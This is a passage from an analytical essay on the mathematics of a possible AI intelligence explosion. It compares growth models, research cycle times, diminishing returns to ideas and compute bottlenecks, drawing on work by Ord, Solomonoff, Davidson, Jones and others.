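| Level | Years, f(I) = I | Years, f(I) = I + I ln I | Years, f(I) = I^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 0.999999 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 5.4 | just under 1 |

Kurzweil had two reasons for preferring the middle column. He found that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by 2005, which looked to him like a double exponential. He also found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge", given finite matter and energy. The second reason is weak because a finite world also rules out unlimited double-exponential growth, which passes 10^100 in the sixth year of this example. All three curves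 must eventually fail, so it is more useful to compare how well they fit before then.

Ord thinks I ln I is plausible if its two factors have different causes. For instance, there might be I researchers, each becoming slightly more productive as their number rises. However, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in I (ln I)^1.01, makes the integral finite and so produces a singularity, while slightly diminishing returns could push growth below exponential.

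The level can also stay low until just before a singularity. If f(I) = e^I and the level starts at 0, the singularity comes after one year, but the level is only 6.9 when 99.9% of that year has passed, and 13.8 when a millionth of the year remains.

No measurement over a limited range can settle whether the integral is finite, because that depends on how f(I) behaves at levels nobody has reached. Suppose an AI measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the level would follow e^(0.05t^2), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times the original level after a year, but there would be no singularity at any date. An exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but the exponent might fall later.

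Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about testing for runaway growth. They propose to estimate r from records of AI performance by measuring how much the speed of improvement rises for each 1% rise in the level. The estimate depends heavily on where the scale's zero is set. Suppose that I grows exponentially, so that r is 1, but the published score is I + 100. When I is 10, a 1% rise in the score is 1.1 points. That is an 11% rise in I, and therefore in speed, so the estimate of r is 11. This contradicts their claim that changing the scale doesn't affect the estimate. They set the zero at the level on a chosen reference date, so choosing a different date could change the answer.

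### Ceilings

The S-shaped curve mentioned earlier, known as logistic growth, follows dI/dt = kI(1 − I/K), where K is the ceiling. Its solution is:

I(t) = K/(1 + (K/I0 − 1) e^(−kt))

The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same starting level and rate, for I0 = 1, k = 1 and K = 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 55 | 52 |
| 6 | 403 | 288 |
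| 8 | 2,981 | 749 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 |

The braking term, I/K, is very small at first, so after four years the logistic curve is only 5% below the exponential. The level rises fastest less than three years later, at 6.9 years, when it reaches half the ceiling. After that, it rises more and more slowly.

Sandberg applies this equation to knowledge. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each discovery makes the remaining ones harder to find. The "singularity" would then be the turning point of the curve, a brief period in which a civilisation goes from almost no technology to nearly all that is possible.

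Growth can be fast even with a ceiling. Adding the same ceiling to the r = 2 rule, so that dI/dt = I^2(1 − I/1,000), keeps the level from becoming infinite, but the level still goes from 10 to 900 in about six weeks. The ordinary logistic curve takes almost seven years to cover the same range.

Ord lists several things that could impose a ceiling.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
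- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Silicon chips may reach their best possible design far below what physics allows.
- Neural networks may also have a best possible form that is far below the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The first self-improving system may have flaws that stop its progress before any of these limits apply.

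These ceilings could be at very different heights, and some physical ones are extremely high. Sandberg calculates that a one-kilogram object one metre in size could hold about 10^43 bits. Expansion into space could not meet exponentially growing demand for material resources indefinitely, because even at the speed of light the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time.

The limits of one technology may be temporary. In Kurzweil's account, which Sandberg summarises, each method of computing grows exponentially until its potential runs out, and then a new method replaces it. The overall trend is a chain of S-shaped curves that can stay roughly exponential if each new method arrives in time. A slowdown in one AI design would therefore be poor evidence of a final ceiling, though nothing guarantees that a replacement will exist.

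Growth can slow down without ever reaching a ceiling. Ord notes that diminishing returns in a power-law model can never halt progress completely, however negative r is. A real system might still stop improving, for example because it has become too complex.

A limit can apply to the speed of improvement instead of the level. If a system can gain at most a fixed number of points per year, its curve approaches a straight line. If its percentage growth has a maximum, the curve approaches an exponential, even if r was previously above 1. In the r = 2 example, where percentage growth rises with the level, a maximum continuous growth rate of 10 per year would take effect at level 10. From then on, the constant-rate model would apply again, with a k ten times as large as at the start. Ord considers a limit of this kind particularly likely, because each round of improvement probably has a minimum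 length.

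## How the length of each cycle limits growth

A minimum cycle length matters because one of the oldest arguments for runaway growth depends on cycles shrinking without limit. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and AI researchers then take over. After the first doubling they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

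Chalmers quotes this series from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, and traces the argument itself to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a less extreme version, in which people keep working and a fixed budget buys machines to join them. Let c be the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then:

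dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that a steady budget R adds machine researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. People working alone would double x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173 per year. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, growth has a returns exponent of 2, so there is a singularity however small the budget is. If the budget R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and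 21.4 years.

The assumptions about labour are more demanding than those about money. The model assumes that each doubling of x takes the same amount of research as the one before, and that the machines are as productive as people from the start. Ord objects that keeping Moore's law going has required more and more labour and capital. Solomonoff noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving, such as transistors after vacuum tubes. He admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. Sandberg points out that the model starts when machines reach nearly human ability, so it doesn't predict when that will happen.

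Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down near that point. But he thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years of the R = 0.1 case. In his model, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before the infinity, when computing power per dollar doubles every 15 days. So even a hundredfold increase requires the cycle to shrink from four years to about two weeks.

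### Moravec's weaker requirement

Moravec at first assumed that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, but later thought this too optimistic. New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He therefore tried an example in which the number of computers and the power of each one both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, which still leads to a singularity. In Kurzweil's version, computing power is only proportional to knowledge, so growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

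The same contrast appears if we count generations of machines. For the table, we assume that the first cycle takes two years and each later cycle shortens in proportion to the speed of the machines doing the work.

| Speed of the nth generation | Time for 10 cycles | Time for 1,000 cycles | Time for infinitely many cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(n−1) times the first | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
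| n² times the first | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| n times the first | 5.9 years | 15 years | No limit |

The squared rule finishes sooner than the doubling rule because its second generation is four times as fast as the first. In the bottom row the machines also improve forever, but the total time grows without limit.

Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes an objection to this kind of model by the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The strength of this objection depends on how steeply returns diminish. In the squared version, if quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of discovery, the two effects cancel and growth is only exponential. If returns diminish less steeply, the singularity still occurs,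 but later.

### Why cycle times must shrink

Solomonoff and Moravec described continuous change, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where each increase in volume has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a continuous model is good enough. When cycles take months or years, as they can in AI research, the steps make a large difference.

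Suppose each cycle takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. In the continuous version of this rule, the level becomes infinite after one year. In the stepwise version it always stays finite, because only a finite number of cycles can finish by any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any other rule for the gain, however steep, and for cycles that get shorter but always take longer than some fixed minimum.

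The doubling time can still shrink towards zero. In this example, the level doubles nearly 11 times during the fifth year and nearly 22 times during the sixth. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that a singularity is coming, so Ord insists on measuring the cycle time separately.

He proves that, in a model with discrete cycles, there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

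- The cycle times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

The level of intelligence grows past every finite number by a fixed date if the cycle times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite total, because infinitely many cycles finish by that date. If the cycle times had an infinite total, only finitely many cycles would fit before any date, so the level would still be finite. If the gains had a finite total, the level would never pass a certain ceiling, even after infinitely many cycles.

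Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on fail the first condition because their total length grows without limit. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on meet it because they add up to two years. If each of these halving cycles adds one point, the level is infinite after two years, even though the gain per cycle never increases. If the gains also halve, from 1 point to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, the second condition fails and the level rises by only two points in total.

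A huge surplus on one condition can't make up for a small shortfall on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n of the time of the first, and each cycle multiplies the level A by 2^A. If the level starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year, the level is a 620-digit number after 25 months, but there is no singularity. In another example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/n of a point. This process reaches a singularity after about 100 years, but after 50 years the level has gained only about 69 points. The theorem determines whether the model's level becomes infinite, which is a poor guide to which process would be more dramatic.

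Chalmers gives an example that meets both conditions. A machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same. Each cycle takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. But intelligence doubles only about six days before the end of the fourth year, and reaches ten times its starting level less than four seconds before the end. Nearly all of the gain in intelligence therefore depends on implausibly short design cycles.

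### What a minimum cycle time does

In a milder case, each cycle raises the level by 10% and takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first cycle takes a year, the times in years are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years. Without a minimum cycle time, infinitely many cycles finish in those ten years.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. Cycles reach this minimum length after about 15 cycles, when almost eight years have passed and the level has risen fourfold. After that, every cycle takes the same time and adds the same percentage, so the constant-rate model applies again, with an improvement rate k five times its starting value. The table gives the level after the last completed cycle.

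| Year | Every cycle takes a year | Cycles shrink without limit | Cycles shrink to a fifth of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 9.9 | 2.4 | 60 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 | Infinite | 10.8 |
| 15 | 4.2 | – | 117 |
| 20 | 6.7 | – | 1,272 |

The first eight years of data on the level would not show whether cycles have a minimum length. If they do, a forecaster who fitted a curve to those years would predict a singularity in year 10, when the actual level would be about 11.

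The minimum cycle length removes the singularity, but the level still ends up rising by 61% a year, compared with 10% if cycles always take a year. Halving the minimum would double the final exponential growth rate.

### What limits the cycle in practice

The length of a cycle in AI research varies widely with the kind of improvement. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and improving a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) takes seconds.

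The hardware loop may even get slower as AI grows. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between planning new capacity and having it. By its estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips that the trend projected for around 2030 would arrive only around 2035. More intelligent designers could shorten some of this work, but construction and manufacturing would still take time.

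Training runs are more flexible, because developers choose how long they last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that runs are likely to last less than 14 or 15 months, since a longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. This limit gets shorter as progress speeds up. Suppose a run must end on a given date and can use only the technology available when it starts. If technology improves at a continuous rate q, a run of length L achieves a result proportional to L e^(−qL), which is largest when L = 1/q. A limit of 14.5 months corresponds to q = 0.83 per year. If progress were ten times as fast, the best length would be about six weeks.

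Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to shorten their training runs, though runs got longer up to 2025. In an update of this analysis, Epoch AI expected leading runs to stop getting longer by around 2027. The interval between public releases is a poor measure of the minimum cycle length. Epoch AI notes in another analysis that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, but the company could already be using the model for its own research.

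Experiments have a minimum length too, if researchers have to train something before they can tell whether an idea works. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could shorten this training by running smaller experiments and stopping each one as soon as the important results are in. They also think progress might come from methods that don't need a new pretraining run, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning (a shorter stage of training that adjusts an existing model). But they note that fine-tuning was getting longer as it became more important.

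Ord doubts that the shortest loops could sustain an explosion by themselves. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but the model inside stays the same, so the gains would probably soon run out. This seems right, though a short loop can speed up a longer one. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and is 30% better than the last, while daily work on its tools adds gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 21%. If each new model allows the same series of gains from tools, and earlier gains carry over, the level rises by 57% every six months instead of 30%. The daily loop makes each six-month cycle more productive, but continued growth still depends on new models.

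### Whether retraining would block acceleration

Tom Davidson examined the longest purely software step, training a new model, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He asks what would happen if every new generation still needed a long training run after AI had taken over all AI research.

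His first analysis starts from an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. When retraining is included, doubling the pace requires research to go twice as fast and training to take half as long. The first five doublings speed up the research. A sixth doubling, in training efficiency, lets developers train an equally capable model with half the compute, and therefore in half the time. The pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

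This result fits the earlier growth rule. If software must double N times before its percentage growth rate doubles, the returns exponent r is 1 + 1/N. Retraining reduces r from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1. In a faster case, where the growth rate would otherwise double each time software doubles, retraining reduces r from 2 to 1.5. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in the scenarios that would have been fastest without it.

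Davidson's second analysis is a simple simulation. It begins when AI has just automated AI research and software efficiency is doubling about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. With retraining, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training. The table shows how many months the simulated software level takes to become infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
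|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, a much larger delay than 20%. Davidson explains that the simulation starts with long training runs even though software progress is already very fast. If automation came gradually, developers would have shortened their runs along the way. The delay therefore depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

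The simulation also trains one model continuously instead of starting each new one from scratch, which may understate how much retraining slows progress. The first analysis assumes that developers can always use an efficiency gain to shorten a training run. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't divide the work among enough chips running at once. But he leaves out improvements that need no retraining, which could make progress faster.

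Ord accepts that shorter and shorter runs would produce a singularity in principle, but expects training time to reach a minimum. On Forethought's central estimate, it might not reach that minimum for a long time. Cutting a 100-day run to ten days, while making research ten times as fast, would take about 20 software doublings, or a million-fold gain in efficiency. Software efficiency could reach its own limit before training time reached its minimum. But in the 10% example, a fourfold gain was enough to cut the cycle to a fifth of its length. How soon the minimum matters depends on how quickly improvements shorten the cycle, and there is little direct evidence about that.

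### From one constant rate to another

If cycle times do reach a minimum before AI reaches a ceiling, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases:

1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and shortens the cycle, so the growth rate climbs and growth is faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the work, the cycle is as short as it can be, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
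4. AI approaches its ceiling, growth slows down, and the level flattens out.

In the 10% example, if each cycle takes at least a fifth of a year and the level cannot exceed 1,000 times its starting value, growth accelerates for about eight years. It then stays close to 61% a year until the ceiling begins to slow it noticeably. The level passes 500 times its starting value about 19 years from the start.

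This sequence assumes that each cycle adds the same percentage. If each one added a fixed number of points instead, the third phase would be a straight line. If the ceiling were only three times the starting level, the system would level off before its cycles reached their minimum length, so there would be no second exponential phase.

An observer in the second phase would see the growth rate rising, but couldn't tell from the level alone where it would settle, because that depends largely on how short the cycle can get. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

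He also warns that growth could be dangerously fast without a singularity. If automation made every stage of research ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

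## Whether ideas or computing power run short

A shorter research cycle speeds up progress only if researchers still find something to improve in each round and have enough chips to test it. Economists have studied the first condition for decades, because every field of research uses up its easier discoveries. The second matters especially in AI, where researchers can't be sure an idea works until they have trained a model with it.

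### Jones's equation

Charles Jones published his equation for the growth of ideas in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is the equation that Ord used earlier to show how efficiency gains can take the place of extra machines:

dI/dt = δ L^λ I^(1−β)

I is software efficiency, L is research labour, δ is a constant, λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers working at the same time make 1.74 times as much progress. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers a fixed team's percentage growth rate by 29%.

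Jones wanted to explain how technology could improve exponentially under these conditions. In Ord's summary of his answer, better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the growing population kept technology improving. If research labour grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of I settles where the two effects balance, which is where λn = βk. Hence:

k = (λ/β) n

The simple model's constant improvement rate may therefore depend on a research effort that never stops growing. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and research labour and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. If hiring stopped, efficiency would rise 2.4-fold over the next year instead of threefold, and 14-fold over five years instead of 243-fold.

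The ratio λ/β measures software returns, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When AI does the research, labour L equals compute C multiplied by software efficiency I, so L^λ becomes C^λ I^λ. With C fixed, this gives the returns exponent found earlier, r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1.

Several papers use the letter r for λ/β instead of for the exponent. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but the ratio doesn't determine how quickly. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3, so each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 1.6, but the exponent is 1.15 and each doubling takes 10% less time.

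### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and found that this measure of research productivity had fallen steeply. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites this work as evidence that steady growth has required ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

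Thorstad uses this pattern to argue against an intelligence explosion. If each improvement takes more research than the last, a self-improving machine's gains will get harder to achieve, so he thinks it implausible that its intelligence would grow at a constant rate for long, let alone an accelerating one.

The main reply is that the amount of research would grow too. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. After software efficiency doubles, the next percentage gain needs 1.41 times as much effective research. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who supply 1.74 times as much effective research, so the growth rate rises by 23%. If β were 0.9, the next gain would need 1.87 times as much, and the growth rate would fall by 7%. Thorstad's argument therefore succeeds if β is greater than λ and fails if it is smaller.

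Bloom's chip data actually favour the reply. An 18-fold increase over about four decades means that research input doubled roughly every ten years, while chip density doubled every two. Each doubling of research came with about five doublings of density, so λ/β was about 5 even though research productivity was collapsing. Falling productivity shows only that β is above zero. (Chips are not software, though, and a better chip design helps AI research only after a factory has made the chips.)

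### Estimates for AI software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of estimating equations like Jones's, with examples ranging from whole economies to software. Eth and Davidson used software returns as their main test of whether automated AI research would accelerate. Neither paper's estimates imply accelerating progress when a fixed team of people does the research and there is no further feedback. If AI does the research, acceleration depends on whether λ/β is above 1.

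A quick way to estimate λ/β is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This follows from k = (λ/β) n, which holds only while efficiency grows at a roughly constant rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the METR economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, makes this estimate with rough figures. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so the paper treats research input as tripling each year. According to a 2024 estimate, training efficiency also tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1.

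Other published estimates of efficiency growth give very different answers. The table keeps the assumption that research input triples every year.

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, leading models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All AI software | 1.1 |
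| 10-fold | All AI software | 2.1 |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from similar evidence, then adjusts for two factors. Compute shortages make extra AI labour less useful, while AI becoming smarter as well as more efficient makes it more useful. The resulting range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, but that figure mostly reflects the width of the range. They treat equal proportional steps within the range as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability above 1.

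*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is almost exactly at the threshold. It finds returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. These ranges are all consistent with both acceleration and slowdown.

### From human researchers to automated ones

All of these ratios come from periods when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to AI researchers requires further assumptions. Cunningham and his co-authors combine people, AI and experiments into a single quantity of research effort, which assumes that an extra unit has the same effect whether it comes from a person or a machine.

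That assumption could be too pessimistic, because the historical data mostly reflect growth in the number of researchers, while AI researchers would also become more capable. Tadepalli points out that in Jones's model, enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people believe this, and if more researchers can't make up for lower quality, improvements in quality may be worth more than the ratio suggests.

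The ratio may also be too optimistic. Some of the largest past gains can't be repeated, because researchers have already removed much of the duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and data. The companies also acquired many more chips over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may depend on having more experiments every year.

METR has tested this more directly by measuring how far AI agents get with the NanoGPT speedrun as they spend more money. Contributors' accounts suggest that each 1% speed-up costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and a colleague compare the agents to an apple picker who can't reach the higher branches and soon runs out of fruit. A more capable agent could reach higher, so the result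 shows a limit on what one generation of AI can do by spending more, not on what a series of improving generations could do.

The historical ratio also doesn't give a separate value for λ. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because the copies tend to have the same ideas. They might also coordinate better than people. Either would change how much a larger AI workforce adds.

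### When labour grows and compute doesn't

If the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has less compute for experiments. This could matter a great deal, since experiments use most of the research compute. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% went to final training runs.

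How much a compute shortage slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, researchers and compute are like taxis and drivers, and extra taxis are useless without more drivers. If σ is infinite, either input can fully replace the other. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A common formula for total research R, with equal weights on labour L and compute C, is:

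R = (L^ρ/2 + C^ρ/2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table starts with L, C and R all equal to 1 and increases only labour.

| σ | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
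| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any σ below 1, compute eventually limits research, so acceleration can't continue forever on a fixed stock of chips. The limit could still be high. Research can rise 16-fold at σ = 0.8, but only double at σ = 0.5. A tenfold increase in labour has almost the same effect at σ = 0.8 as at σ = 1, so small increases in labour may reveal little about the effect of a very large one.

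Compute can also prevent acceleration without imposing a limit. When σ is 1, total research is L^α C^(1−α), where α is labour's weight, and the returns to AI labour alone are αλ/β. If λ/β is 1.6 and α is one half, those returns are 0.8, so progress slows even though extra labour always helps.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changes in the relative prices of compute and researchers between 2014 and 2024. If a company shifts strongly towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably substitutes.

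They fitted the data in two ways. Labour and compute are substitutes in the first version, which counts compute directly, but complements in the second, which allows for the growing size of leading models. The results differ because the two versions make different assumptions about how much compute a useful experiment needs. If a company has ten times as many chips but its leading model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run ten times as many small experiments but no more full-sized ones than before.

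The unresolved question is whether small experiments are good enough. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%. If σ is 1, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour, which would make shortages fairly mild. But these are guesses about an unfamiliar situation, and σ could fall as compute becomes scarcer. An experiment that randomly assigned teams different amounts of labour and compute would give better evidence. Cunningham and his co-authors propose one, along with a cheaper survey asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

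Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithms also depended heavily on scale, which suggests that a compute shortage would make new ones less useful. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

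Data could run short as well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on both data and compute among the things that could slow software progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text can probably provide only a one-time gain, but AI systems might help create new exercises for later stages of training.

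### How far software alone could go

The Forethought paper combines these uncertainties in a simulation. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays fixed, and σ is assumed to be 1.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because they allow for duplicated effort and scarce compute. The median corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 on labour. If that exponent also applied afterwards, software returns of 1.2 would make each doubling of efficiency only about 3% quicker than the last, so most of the change would come from the initial jump.

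They then ask how many years of recent AI progress would fit into a shorter period.

| Progress, at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total progress, and the simulation assumes that software has recently provided half of it. Fitting three years of progress into one through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress, an average speed-up of six times. The median initial speed-up of eight times would be enough if the pace held steady. Fitting ten years into one would take an average speed-up of 20 times, which would usually require further acceleration.

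The result also depends on how much room for improvement remains. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could rise by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 before reaching its limits. In their model, returns fall steadily to zero as software approaches the limit, so returns that start at 1.2 drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach it. From then on, progress would slow down, though it might still be very fast.

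Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. Holding compute fixed probably makes the numbers too low, since companies would keep buying chips, but assuming that σ is 1 could make them too high. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that such an explosion would raise algorithmic efficiency by much more than a factor of ten.

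### Automating only part of the research

The simulation begins after AI has taken over all the research. Before then, the tasks that only people can do may slow research as a whole. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, says that how much AI speeds up a field depends on three things: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

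Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

The model treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so efficiency gains alone can't raise research output without limit while some tasks still need people. If AI can perform half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise total research only about sixfold. If it can perform 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

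Greater capability cannot make up for a shortage of computing power. If AI could perform every task, but the available chips ran only enough AI to match nine times the human workforce, humans and AI together would do ten times the original amount of research. Learning new tasks would spread the same AI labour more thinly.

Tadepalli measures capability growth by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research and software tasks take people. This gives returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both central estimates are above 1, but when the inputs are sampled at random from their uncertainty distributions, an explosion follows in only 49% of cases.

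Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the cases. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth leads to an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Estimates of that growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and finding the true figure would settle more of the question than knowing everything else in the model perfectly.

The 49% is an incomplete forecast because "compute" in this model means only the compute that runs AI researchers. Shortages of compute for experiments or for training new models could still prevent an explosion in the cases where the model predicts one.

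### Loops through chips and money

AI could feed back into its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or earning money to pay for more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

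Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. On its own, each technology would grow more slowly than exponentially, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each one's progress speeds up by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, and growth is faster than exponential.

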